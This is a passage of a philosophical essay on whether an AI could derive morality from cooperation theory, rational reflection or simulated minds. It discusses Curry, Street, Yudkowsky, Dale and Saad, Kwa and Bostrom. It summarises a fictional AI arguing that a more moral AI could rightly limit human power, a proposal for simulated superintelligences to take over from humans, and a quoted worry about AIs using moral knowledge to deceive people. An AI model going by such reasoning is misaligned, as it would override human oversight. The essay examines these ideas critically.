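| Contests, for the one who shows strength | Bravery | 32 |
| Contests, for the one who gives way | Respect for superiors | 35 |
| Dividing something disputed | Fairness | 9 |
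| Deciding who keeps something disputed | Respect for property | 54 |

The descriptions came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The researchers used a standard sample meant to keep the societies as independent of one another as possible, and every society had at least 1,200 pages of material. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph, and a third reader who didn't know the hypothesis read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They found 962 observations of people approving or disapproving of one of the seven behaviours, and in 961 of them people approved. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

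The method made a score as high as 961 out of 962 likely. The coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and those phrases already imply approval. They also counted both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise as reciprocity, so a vengeful society and a forgiving one would both support the theory. Fairness did worst, with the coders at first agreeing about it only slightly more often than chance, largely because the third coder had included every kind of sharing. Curry and colleagues think nine societies is an underestimate, since ethnographers weren't looking for these seven values, and better-documented societies did tend to show more of them.

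Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, repeated the exercise on 256 societies, using a computer to recognise the vocabulary of each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. They checked the computer's results against the earlier coding by hand. The sample is much larger, but it comes from the same archive and so has the same faults. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that research of this kind suffers from missing data and unrepresentative sampling.

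Other critics think the theory leaves out too much of morality. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, it neglects disgust. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of corpses. When a man has sex with a pig, Bloom wrote, it is hardly plausible that people are upset because he is a bad cooperator. The psychologists Smith and Kurzban gave the example of the ban on selling a kidney, which stops a deal that would benefit both sides.

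Curry and colleagues answered that much of sexual morality may be cooperation about sex. They reasonably noted that infidelity breaks an exchange and incest harms relatives, but they also suggested that people look down on bestiality because it hints that a man can't attract a mate. If explanations like that are allowed, one could find a cooperative purpose for almost any rule. The theory also allows people to condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with a larger cooperation, which makes a clear counterexample hard to find.

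Even if the results are right, they don't decide between the cooperation view and the contingency view, because all 60 societies are made up of humans, who have the same kind of brain and a long shared ancestry. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect every human society to approve of helping one's children. Only evidence from agents with a different history could decide between the two views, which is why computer experiments on cooperating agents matter.

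The seven values are also not ranked. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family above the group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, recalled that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right over his father. An AI that had derived both loyalty to family and loyalty to the group still could not determine whether the son should report his father.

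### When Millidge's conditions fail

Millidge doesn't claim that cooperation appears everywhere. He lists conditions for it, and the repeated game shows why several of them matter.

For cooperation to arise this way, agents need roughly equal power. In the formula above, the 1 at the end of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) is what a player gets after cooperation breaks down. A strong agent that can take things from others gets more. If it would get 2, the required chance of another round rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it would get 3, no chance is high enough, and the strong agent has no selfish reason to cooperate. Millidge notes that an agent stronger than any other individual may still be weaker than the others united. The economist Herbert Gintis, commenting on Curry's study, thought that something like this happened to human ancestors once they had lethal weapons. Any man could kill any other in his sleep,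 so strength alone no longer secured the top position. A single AI more powerful than everyone else combined would not face this threat, and Millidge agrees that everything would then depend on the values its makers gave it.

Their dealings also have to be positive-sum, meaning both sides can gain. Humans want many things at different times, so they can nearly always find something to trade. An AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers would find much less to trade. If every interaction had a winner and a loser, there would be no mutual gains for fairness or gratitude to protect.

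Reputation matters because a cheat whom nobody remembers has nothing to lose. Suppose that others find out about a defection with probability q, and that an undiscovered cheat carries on as before. The chance of another round needed for cooperation is then 1/(1 + q). This is still 0.5 if others always find out, but rises to about 0.91 if they find out one time in ten. AIs might be very good at detecting cheats, because they could inspect each other's code and remember everything. Millidge argues that many human values exist to prevent cheating, so they would largely disappear in a society where nobody could cheat. Such a society could cooperate far better than humans do and have a less recognisable morality.

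Communication lets agents make agreements, warn each other about cheats and sort out misunderstandings. Large-scale cooperation is hard without enough of it. But AIs that communicate a great deal, for example by passing their internal states directly to one another, might merge into a single agent. It is unclear whether there would then be separate parties who could owe each other anything.

The last condition is limited computation. Millidge thinks that rules such as "do not steal" are summaries of game theory, which people use because they can't work out every case. An agent that could work out every case would need no rules. It would keep calculating when to defect, even if it always concluded that it should wait.

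This last claim seems too strong. Bob prefers a fixed cleaning schedule because he can't inspect Alice's reasoning, and thinking faster would only make her better at inventing excuses. The person who helps without considering what they would have to give up could easily have worked it out. So even an agent with unlimited computing power would have a reason to bind itself to rules, as long as others couldn't inspect its reasoning. Rules would lose most of their use only among highly intelligent agents whose reasoning was open to inspection.

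Such an agent might behave well without holding moral values. One commenter on Millidge's talk observed that people drop habits once those habits stop being useful, as children stop asking their parents for lifts when they grow up. If AIs cooperated out of habits like that, they would betray their allies once betrayal benefited them, and the commenter didn't consider this friendship. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson expects that, with enough evolution, human descendants, biological or artificial, will simply know that they want more descendants. They would follow norms if their neighbours punished them for breaking them, but only as a way to have more descendants.

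The cooperate-without-looking model partly answers this. If partners can detect an agent that is always looking for a better offer, they will avoid it, and agents that really value their friends will do better. But this depends on how well partners can tell the two kinds of agent apart, and a clever, calculating agent has a strong incentive to hide that it is calculating.

### Too many equilibria

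Suppose all of Millidge's conditions hold. The mathematics still has a serious problem, because it supports a great deal besides fair cooperation.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The folk theorem is, roughly, that when a game is repeated and the players are patient enough, any achievable division of the payoffs can result from an equilibrium if each player gets more than the worst the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that worst payoff is 1 a round, so mutual cooperation at 3 each is one equilibrium among infinitely many.

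A lord and a serf play a repeated game. In odd rounds they both cooperate and get 3 each. In even rounds the serf cooperates and the lord defects, so the lord gets 5 and the serf gets 0. The lord averages about 4 a round and the serf about 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect in every later round and get 1 each. When the chance of another round is 0.85, neither can gain by departing from the pattern, so the serf keeps cooperating even though he does badly. The same threat that sustains cooperation between equals can therefore also sustain this unequal arrangement.

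Larger groups can sustain a caste system in much the same way. People shun anyone who eats with an outcaste and anyone who fails to join in the shunning. Each person may privately dislike the rule and still do best to follow it. Feuds are also an equilibrium, since permanent mutual defection is one, and they are common. In surveys that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 accepted vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate.

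Milder differences cause the same problem. In the model of Lie-Panis and colleagues, under some conditions, either the lenient rule or the strict one can sustain cooperation. A machine that knew every number in the model couldn't tell which rule a particular society had adopted.

Defenders of the cooperation view can reply that selection between groups removes the bad equilibria. Two fair cooperators together produce 6 a round, while the lord and the serf together average 5.5, so fair societies should grow faster and others should copy them. Millidge gives the example of liberalism, which let people who disagreed work together, and says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

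This reply has some merit, but competition between groups selects for whatever helps a group win. *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) points out that in war, people cooperate with their own side in order to harm the other. Obedience and bravery may then help a group more than equal sharing does. Several of the liberal societies that did so well in the nineteenth century also ruled large empires, whose subjects they didn't treat as equals. The reply gives a reason to expect solidarity within a group, but very little reason to expect decency towards outsiders.

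Agents might instead bargain their way to a single answer. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that only one division satisfies a few plausible conditions, and that it maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. If two people are dividing 10 units and neither gets anything without a deal, they get 5 each. If one of them would have 6 without a deal, the product is largest when that person takes 8 and the other takes 2. Bargaining does give a unique answer, but that answer carries over any inequality present at the start. Curry and colleagues accept this, and describe fair division as division in proportion to bargaining power, so shares are equal only when the parties have equal power.

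People who bargain also disagree about what fairness requires. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

Evolution can settle on an unequal division even when the players are identical. This is a problem for the most promising reply, which is that a solution favouring one player seems to have no basis if nothing distinguishes them. Suppose that pairs meet at random to divide a cake, and each player names a share. If the two shares add up to more than the whole, both get nothing. A population is stable if everyone asks for half, but also if half the members ask for two-thirds and the other half ask for one-third. The modest players always get a third. The greedy ones get two-thirds when they meet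 a modest partner and nothing when they meet another greedy one, which also averages a third. A newcomer who asks for half succeeds only with modest partners and averages a quarter, so asking for half can't spread.

Any visible difference between players makes unequal customs more likely. If some players are blue and others green, they can settle on a custom that blues take two-thirds and greens take one-third whenever the two meet. Once everyone expects this, no green gains by asking for more, so the custom is as stable as equal division even though the colours mean nothing.

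Symmetry does lead to fairness if the players choose the rules without knowing which colour they will be. Millidge mentions this idea, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls. But real blues know their colour, and nothing in the game gives them a reason to ignore it. Someone who argues that blues ought to ignore it is making a moral argument rather than appealing to self-interest, and rationalists think a machine could make such an argument.

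A machine could use the mathematics of cooperation to rule out some social arrangements. For example, no society of rough equals could last if everyone betrayed their partners at the first opportunity. But fair dealing, tribute, caste and feud would all remain possible, and the machine would need at least some human history to learn which of them humans chose.

### Those who can't retaliate

Some particular intuitions are also hard to explain on this view, including the ones about the dog, the drowning stranger and Haidt's siblings. Curry's theory covers the avoidance of inbreeding, but it doesn't easily explain why people condemn the siblings.

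The stranger in the river is a little easier. A push is hard to explain away, while someone who didn't throw a rope can say that he didn't see the man or couldn't find a rope in time. A community may punish pushing more severely because it can be surer of what happened. This is a guess, though, and the strict-rules model could instead support a duty to rescue that allows no excuses. Only some legal systems impose a general duty to rescue.

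The dog is the hardest case for this view. Cooperation explains why the sitter shouldn't break a promise to a friend, because the friend can be angry, tell others and refuse favours later. The dog can't tell others or refuse favours, yet most people think the sitter would wrong the dog as well as the friend. Most people also think it is possible to wrong other people's babies, people too ill ever to repay anyone, and people not yet born. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if humans lived among rational creatures too weak to make humans feel the effects of their resentment, the laws of humanity would require gentle treatment of them, but justice would not. Another commenter on Millidge's talk said, more grimly, that what humans have done to the other beings on the planet is not encouraging.

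Defenders could say that kindness to the weak signals that a person can be trusted. People who hold back from cruelty only when the victim can hit back are plainly weighing the consequences for themselves, so it would be wise not to befriend anyone who mistreats dogs. This probably explains part of the disapproval. But nobody distrusts a person for kicking a football. Observers learn something about a person who kicks a dog only if they already think a dog's pain should matter to a decent person, and the theory of cooperation doesn't explain why they think so.

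Concern for animals has also grown in many countries over the past two centuries, although animals have gained no bargaining power. Vallstrom expects people to become more considerate as they grow richer, because giving something up is then a smaller sacrifice. The experiments he cites have mixed results. When more money is at stake in a sharing game, people accept unfair offers more readily, but players who alone decide how much to give away offer a smaller share. Some studies also find people more willing to lie when there is more to gain.

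## The view that reasoning alone can reach moral truth

Cooperation explains why the sitter should keep a promise to the dog's owner, but it doesn't explain why the dog's pain matters. Rationalists think that anyone who understands what suffering is can see by reasoning clearly that it is bad, whoever suffers, much as anyone who understands addition can see that 2 + 3 = 5. If they are right, a machine wouldn't need a childhood or an evolutionary past to work this out, although it would need some way to learn what suffering is.

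### Sidgwick's axioms

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic version of this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He found that each rule of ordinary morality, such as keeping promises or telling the truth, became vague or needed exceptions when he examined it closely. A few abstract principles held up better. One is that if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Point of View of the Universe* summarises two more. Prudence requires people to aim at their own good over their whole lives, and benevolence requires rational beings to promote the good of everyone.

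Sidgwick accepted a principle that struck him as true only if its terms were clear, it survived careful reflection, it was consistent with the other principles, and other competent thinkers agreed with it. He had trouble with consistency. Sometimes a person can do the most good for everyone only by giving up a great deal, perhaps even their life. Sidgwick thought it was reasonable to make the sacrifice and also reasonable to refuse, and never found an argument that settled the matter. He called this the dualism of practical reason. A machine that followed his method perfectly might be unable to settle it either.

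The contemporary philosopher Michael Huemer defends a more modest intuitionism. He argues that if something seems true to a person, they have some reason to believe it unless they have grounds for doubt. He applies this to perception, memory and mathematics as well as ethics, so anyone who dismisses moral intuitions altogether has to explain why they trust the others. Huemer distrusts intuitions that evolution or culture would probably have produced whether or not they were true. He has more confidence in formal ones, such as the principle that "better than" is transitive, so that if a walk is better than a nap and a nap beats a headache, the walk must also beat the headache. But formal principles leave open much of what is good or bad, so a machine could satisfy this one and still rank paperclips above people.

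### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that evolution threatens far more than a few suspicious intuitions. The argument of Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists believe that some truths about value hold independently of what anyone values, or would value after reflection.
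3. Either the influence of selection had no relation to these truths, or it had some relation.
4. If it had none, most human value judgments are probably wrong, because only a lucky coincidence could have made them right.
5. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths.
6. But there is a better scientific explanation of human values that doesn't mention such truths.
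7. So realists must accept either a far-fetched scepticism or a bad scientific explanation.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. The opposite judgments are possible, but creatures who lived by them would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances required them to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She thinks selection shaped simple tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than complete moral judgments, and that these tendencies influenced what people concluded once they could reason in language.

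The fourth premise compares evolution to wind and tides pushing a boat whose owner hopes to reach Bermuda. A realist may answer that humans have a compass, because they can reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that people can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, so if evolution distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones used for testing.

Street's sixth premise compares two explanations of why ancestors who cared for their children did better. On the tracking account, they did better because they had grasped the truth that they ought to care for their children. On what Street calls the adaptive link account, they did better because their care helped more of their children survive. The reflex to pull a hand away from a hot surface helps in the same way, without being true or false. The adaptive link account is simpler, and it also explains the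 widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse. Realists who think this tendency is mistaken can't explain it as the grasp of a truth. Street's case is strongest against realists who think that moral truths have no effects in the physical world. Such truths can't harm anyone the way a fire or a predator can, so it is hard to see how noticing them would have kept an ancestor alive.

Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. If so, a machine with different attitudes wouldn't be overlooking any such truth when it reached different conclusions, and a machine with no attitudes would have nothing to reason from. Street thus reaches something close to the contingency view by philosophical argument.

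### Which beliefs survive

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it are flawed. Others identify value with natural facts, such as facts about what makes a creature's life go well. Natural selection could have made people sensitive to those facts, as it did to fires and cliffs. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because people must also have judged correctly which natural facts are the valuable ones, and selection influenced that judgment too.

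Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, selection led people to many correct judgments by making them like and seek pleasant things and dislike and avoid painful ones, without any ancestor having to detect value. If they are not, people are badly mistaken, and a realist can admit it. This is a fair defence for someone who already believes that pain is bad, but it doesn't help a machine that is still trying to find out whether it is.

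The lecture handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response to Street, that her argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. This would be a problem for her, because her own case for the adaptive link account relies on reasons for believing one explanation over another. But moral reasons seem more vulnerable to her argument than reasons for belief. An animal with very poor standards of evidence could walk off a cliff, so selection had a more obvious way to favour fairly sound reasoning about the physical world than to favour sound moral judgments about strangers.

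The most ambitious reply uses this last point to defend realism. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept that evolution debunks much of morality. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves, their families and their friends. It doesn't easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since anyone who acted on that belief would have put themselves at a disadvantage by helping their rivals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people reached this belief by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it helped with practical problems, but people can also apply it to subjects that never helped anyone survive, such as higher mathematics. If this is right, evolution undermines egoism but not benevolence, which resolves Sidgwick's dualism.

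Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and impartiality* (2014) that the argument is self-defeating. Benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what is good. Utilitarians add the belief that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If that explanation debunks the belief, benevolent people have much less left to promote. If it doesn't, partiality towards one's family might survive its evolutionary explanation too. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is itself open to debunking. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, still finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism but is more sceptical overall, partly because careful thinkers disagree.

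Kahane's objection seems hard to answer by reasoning alone. The natural answer is that people know suffering is bad because they have felt it, regardless of what gave them the capacity to feel it. That may well be correct, but it makes this knowledge depend on experience, which the view was supposed to do without. A machine that had never felt anything would have to rely on others' testimony that pain is bad.

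### A correct machine and the people it disagrees with

Suppose a machine accepts that suffering is bad and that everyone's good counts equally. It will agree with people that the sitter should stay with the dog, as long as the harm to the dog outweighs the lost holiday. It will disagree with many of them about the stranger in the river, because benevolence alone gives no reason to think that pushing him in is worse than leaving him to drown. It will also find nothing wrong with what Haidt's siblings did. And it may think a mother is wrong to pay for her daughter's piano lessons when the same money could treat strangers for malaria.

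So this machine might have found the correct morality and still predict poorly what people will say. It might decide that people should go on believing that pushing is worse, because the belief prevents murders, even though it disagrees with them. Not every rationalist machine would give these answers. Kant thought that reason forbids treating people merely as means, and a machine that followed him might agree with the majority about the push.

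Jessica Taylor's short story "Moral Reality Check" imagines how moral truth could help with prediction. A company trains an AI to predict human writing. To do this, the AI needs to know what people want, but simulating how those wants evolved would take too much computation. It instead models human goals as a true ethics distorted by evolution and other things. An engineer strengthens the AI's concepts of pure reason and morality and then talks to it. It defends something like Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. It adds that humans break even their own laws, that a more moral AI could rightly limit their power, and that humans might die out after losing their jobs and land in fair competition. The engineers then tune a second version to criticise the first, and it objects that a test of consistency would allow horrible intentions if they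 were consistent.

The story is fiction, not evidence about how language models work. Its central idea also requires human moral errors to point in different directions, which they may not. Averaging many poor measurements of a star's position gives a good estimate if the errors are scattered, but not if every telescope is off slightly to the left. If Street is right about the source of human moral errors, they are mostly biased towards relatives, allies and one's own group. An AI that looked for the ethics behind human writing would probably mistake this bias for part of the truth. To remove it, the AI would already have to know which human values were distorted.

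### What to do with a debunked value

The same problem faces people who want an AI to follow human values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains debunking with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill that causes it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab grows wild there), but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. Some of these arguments challenge a particular value, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species, while others, like Street's, apply to all values.

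Building an AI that simply does what people want doesn't avoid the issue, because people also have preferences about changing their minds, as Dale and Saad point out. Someone who favours their own group may want to stop after learning where the feeling came from. An AI serving this person has to decide whether to act on the prejudice or on the wish to be rid of it. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, doesn't avoid the issue either. Choosing that instruction is a value judgment, so a sufficiently general debunking argument would undermine it too.

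These arguments also pose practical dangers. Dale and Saad doubt that anyone could hide them from a very capable AI, since it could find them online or invent them. If it first encountered them after training and testing, its values might change unexpectedly. Its developers could try to train it to accept the good arguments and reject the bad ones, but philosophers don't agree on which are which. An AI might also apply a good lesson too widely. For example, it might learn to reject contempt for other species because that contempt grew out of tribal feeling, and then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

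Dale and Saad would rather have an AI change its values too little than too much. They argue that people can correct a missed moral improvement later, but a single mistaken change could make a safe and powerful AI dangerous. They suggest a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Each reads invented evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution, then votes on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

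This is only a sketch of a test, without results. A parliament like this would probably protect against sudden bad ideas, but it would also protect old ones. In 1800 it might have taken a long time to condemn slavery, and enslaved people would have suffered during the delay.

### From knowing to caring

The forum essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if moral realism is true, a very intelligent AI would discover that some things are worth pursuing and, if it were fully rational, would pursue them. An AI that started out with the goal of making paperclips would therefore probably abandon it. The essay gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%.

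The main example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. He makes no mistake about the facts, yet he seems irrational. The essay argues that a fully rational person would drop the indifference, and that a fully rational AI would likewise see that happiness is better than paperclips.

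Defenders of orthogonality often say that it is easy to imagine a brilliant AI that only wants paperclips. The essay makes the good reply that it is also easy to imagine someone who thinks evolution is false but is brilliant at everything else, and that this doesn't make such a person a likely result of better reasoning.

The Tuesday example supports the essay less than it seems to. The man already cares about his pain on the other six days, and on Tuesdays once they arrive. He can correct himself by noticing that the day of the week makes no difference to what he cares about. An AI that has never cared about anyone's pain has no such inconsistency to notice. The example shows how reasoning can make existing concerns consistent, but the paperclip case requires reasoning to create a new concern.

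The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a related objection, that an agent of any intelligence could follow any course of action if it had a strong enough standing desire to do so. The author answers that engineers don't write desires into modern AIs directly but train them and see what develops. That is true, but it seems to support Bostrom's objection at least as much, because if engineers can't choose what an AI will want, they can't be sure that it will want what is right.

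One commenter on the essay notes that a machine with any combination of intelligence and goal may be possible in principle, even if some combinations are much easier to build than others. People often confuse these two claims, and the orthogonality thesis is usually about what is possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, raises a doubt closer to the question of what is easy to build. He finds it strange that an AI could master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't think it is trivial, which seems about right.

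### Minds that no argument moves

Yudkowsky objects more generally to the hope that any sufficiently advanced mind would come to accept the right morality. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argues that for every argument, some possible mind would not accept it.

Yudkowsky first argues against universally compelling arguments by counting possible minds. About two to the power of a trillion minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. The count can't settle the matter, because some claims are true of all these minds, such as the claim that a trillion bits are enough to specify each one. His physical argument is better. When a machine accepts an argument, something in it changes, perhaps the output of a transistor to +3 volts. Engineers could build a nearly identical machine with an extra part that sets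 the output to −3 volts instead. Yudkowsky pictures the part as a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor. If an argument compelled every possible mind, this part would somehow have to fail, even though nobody had built anything into the machine that could stop it.

Removing all the machine's assumptions so that it can judge without bias doesn't help either. A mind needs some way of getting from evidence to conclusions. If engineers removed that too, Yudkowsky says, the machine would be as unable to reason as a rock.

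The obvious reply is that mathematics has the same problem. Engineers could also build a machine that rejects the proof that there is no largest prime number, and nobody would conclude that prime numbers are a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky accepts this point about statistics. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, giving a chance of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 that the next ball will be red. A mind with different prior beliefs about the barrel could follow the laws of probability and get 2/7. Yudkowsky concludes that reasoning can be valid without being able to persuade every possible mind, rather than that statistics is arbitrary.

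The example of mathematics is therefore a reply to anyone who uses the argument to show that there are no moral truths, but not to Yudkowsky, who concludes that nobody can rely on an AI to become moral just because it is intelligent.

Mathematics and morality also differ in a way that makes the comparison less encouraging. A machine needs correct arithmetic to build bridges that stay up, so almost any training on difficult tasks will push it towards correct arithmetic. It can build those bridges without thinking that suffering matters. A commenter on one of Dai's essays made a similar point about societies. If correct morality were as useful as correct mathematics, societies with a more correct morality should do noticeably better than others, and the commenter saw no evidence that they do. On the cooperation view, some pressure of this kind exists, but it mostly favours fair dealing among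 rough equals, which gives a machine no reason to care about the dog's suffering.

### Logic about a fixed subject

As a teenager, Yudkowsky held a strong version of the rationalist hope. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls believing that he knew nothing about morality, since he couldn't trust the evolution that had made him, and that a superintelligent machine could work it out. He later asked how he could have programmed such a machine, or recognised its answer as being about morality. Someone who thinks that beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds arguably has no beliefs about beavers at all, rather than false ones. Similarly, people who throw away every moral intuition no longer have a subject to be right or wrong about. They also throw away the intuition that evolution is a bad source of morality. Yudkowsky concluded that people have to start from some of what evolution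 gave them, and can criticise it from there.

Yudkowsky's 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged* gives logic a larger role. In its example, three people find a pie at the same moment. Yancy thinks each should get a third, while Zaire wants all of it and thinks that would be fair. Yudkowsky says fairness in this simple case just is equal division, so Zaire is talking about something else rather than offering a rival theory of fairness. He thinks moral intuitions identify the subject of morality, as axioms make clear that mathematicians are discussing the counting numbers and not some other structure. Once the subject is fixed, he argues, what is right follows as a matter of logic, so nobody could make it right to kill babies by rewriting a stone tablet or rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it.

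A paperclip maximiser could accept all of this and go on making paperclips without making a logical mistake. Street (2006) discusses similar views and declines to call them realist. She argues that if humans and other creatures use "good" for different things, the two groups are talking past each other, and no independent standard shows that either is mistaken. Yudkowsky would reply that saving lives really is better than making paperclips, by any standard a human could mean.

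On this view, moral truths resemble mathematical ones, but a machine that has only mathematics can't find them. It could explore many possible rules for ranking actions, but it couldn't tell from mathematics which one is morality. That information is in human brains, as Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008. He agrees with rationalists that moral truths don't change with people's opinions, and with the contingency view that a machine has to look to human brains to find them.

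Dai's reply, *Morality Isn't Logical*, accepts that someone could study a person's moral thinking as an algorithm, but points out that the same is true of literary criticism. Mathematics is special because people can check a proof and, if the system is consistent, accept the conclusion without worrying that another proof will show the opposite. Moral philosophers have no such method, and one moral argument often overturns another. For all anyone knows, Dai writes, a person who reasons about fairness "may just be taking a random walk" from one conclusion to the next. The person might have reached a different conclusion after hearing the same arguments in a different order or in a different mood.

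One commenter answered that the followers of Pythagoras also reasoned badly about numbers and split into factions over them, but later mathematicians still made the subject precise. Ethics may likewise be at an early stage. Dai agreed that this was possible but saw less reason for hope. People looking for a precise theory of rational choice can expect the right answer to be fairly simple, which helps them recognise it. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, people can't use simplicity as a guide in ethics.

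Geometry may be a better comparison than arithmetic. For two thousand years nearly everyone accepted Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, although many mathematicians thought it less obvious than his other axioms and tried to prove it from them. Mathematicians then found that replacing it produced other geometries that were just as consistent. Physicists can measure which geometry fits physical space, but nobody has a comparable way to measure which morality is correct. Dai's worry about order makes this problem more serious for anyone who wants an AI to work out what people would value after long reflection. Two equally careful AIs could start from the same human intuitions, consider the same arguments in different orders, and reach different moralities.

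## The view that simulating other minds can supply moral knowledge

If one reasoner's conclusions depend on the order in which arguments come up, a machine could instead work out what thousands of other minds would say about promises, cruelty or fairness, and give their agreement more weight than any single verdict. This method, called subjunctive simulation, doesn't always require running a copy of anyone. For example, a chess player can predict that her opponent will retake the queen without copying the opponent's brain.

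Writers have proposed consulting species that evolve inside a computer, superintelligent AIs elsewhere in the universe, agents who reason about one another, and living people given more time to think. Most of these ideas were first meant to give a powerful AI tolerable goals, so some aim for an outcome people could accept rather than for moral truth.

### Rerunning evolution

The most literal proposal is to simulate the evolution of many social species and record how often each value appears. The machine starts with physical laws, or a simplified version of them, and an environment with pressures like those on human ancestors. It then computes many generations of selection and some cultural history. If nearly every species with language condemned broken promises but only a few condemned secret sex between siblings, the judgment about promises would look less like an accident of primate ancestry.

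Kwa (2022), in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, makes a similar suggestion for a different purpose. If nobody can put human values into an AI directly, people could let simulated creatures evolve into superintelligences that take over from humans. Kwa gives this less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. The argument for it is that although a list of human values is fragile, the process that produced those values might be less so. Kwa takes seriously the possibility that simulating fewer than 100 features of human evolution, perhaps including romantic pair-bonds, would be enough to produce values at least half as good as those humans would reach after reflection.

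Others doubt this. In a discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one participant compared evolution to a gun that has fired one bullet. It can probably fire another, but nobody should expect the second bullet to hit the first. A commenter on Kwa's post thought that rerunning evolution from chimpanzees might well produce creatures with fairly similar values, but that rerunning it from the first RNA probably wouldn't.

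Another commenter thought that basic cooperative values would require far less than simulated evolution, because they emerge from repeated games. The exception was respect for weaker creatures, for which the commenter suggested a game where players don't know whether they will be an animal or a human in the next round. That might work, but whoever sets up such a game has already decided that animals should count.

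In principle, this method needs only physics, the conditions on Earth, and an enormous amount of computing. In practice, it also requires natural history to pick the right hundred features and knowledge of what humans value to check them. The same commenter who mentioned chimpanzees expected very similar values if someone reran evolution and kept only the runs that matched various pieces of text. That would probably work, but it would rely on text written by humans.

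### Asking distant AIs for instructions

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considers what programmers could do if they had to build a superintelligence before they knew how to specify human values. He suggests making the AI follow the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the universe or in other universes.

The AI searches its own model of the world for alien superintelligences and predicts what each would do if a screen popped up describing the AI's situation and asking for a program to run. It adopts the instructions it predicts as its goal, so it doesn't need to exchange messages with the aliens. An alien AI with kind makers might reply with a program that carries out the considered wishes of whichever civilisation built the AI that asked. It might also reply with a program that serves only its own interests.

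In an earlier version of the proposal, the AI would copy whatever alien AIs build, which required a way to measure how good a copy is. People consider a large human more similar to a small human than to a cylinder with the large human's size and mass, but a crude physical measure gives the opposite answer. If the AI asks for instructions instead, it leaves this kind of problem to the aliens.

Bostrom also describes a version based on trade. The programmers give their AI a side interest in "cookies", small objects such as a particular data file, which it wants alien AIs to make in their own regions. Leaving out a tiny extra term, its total score is

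U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

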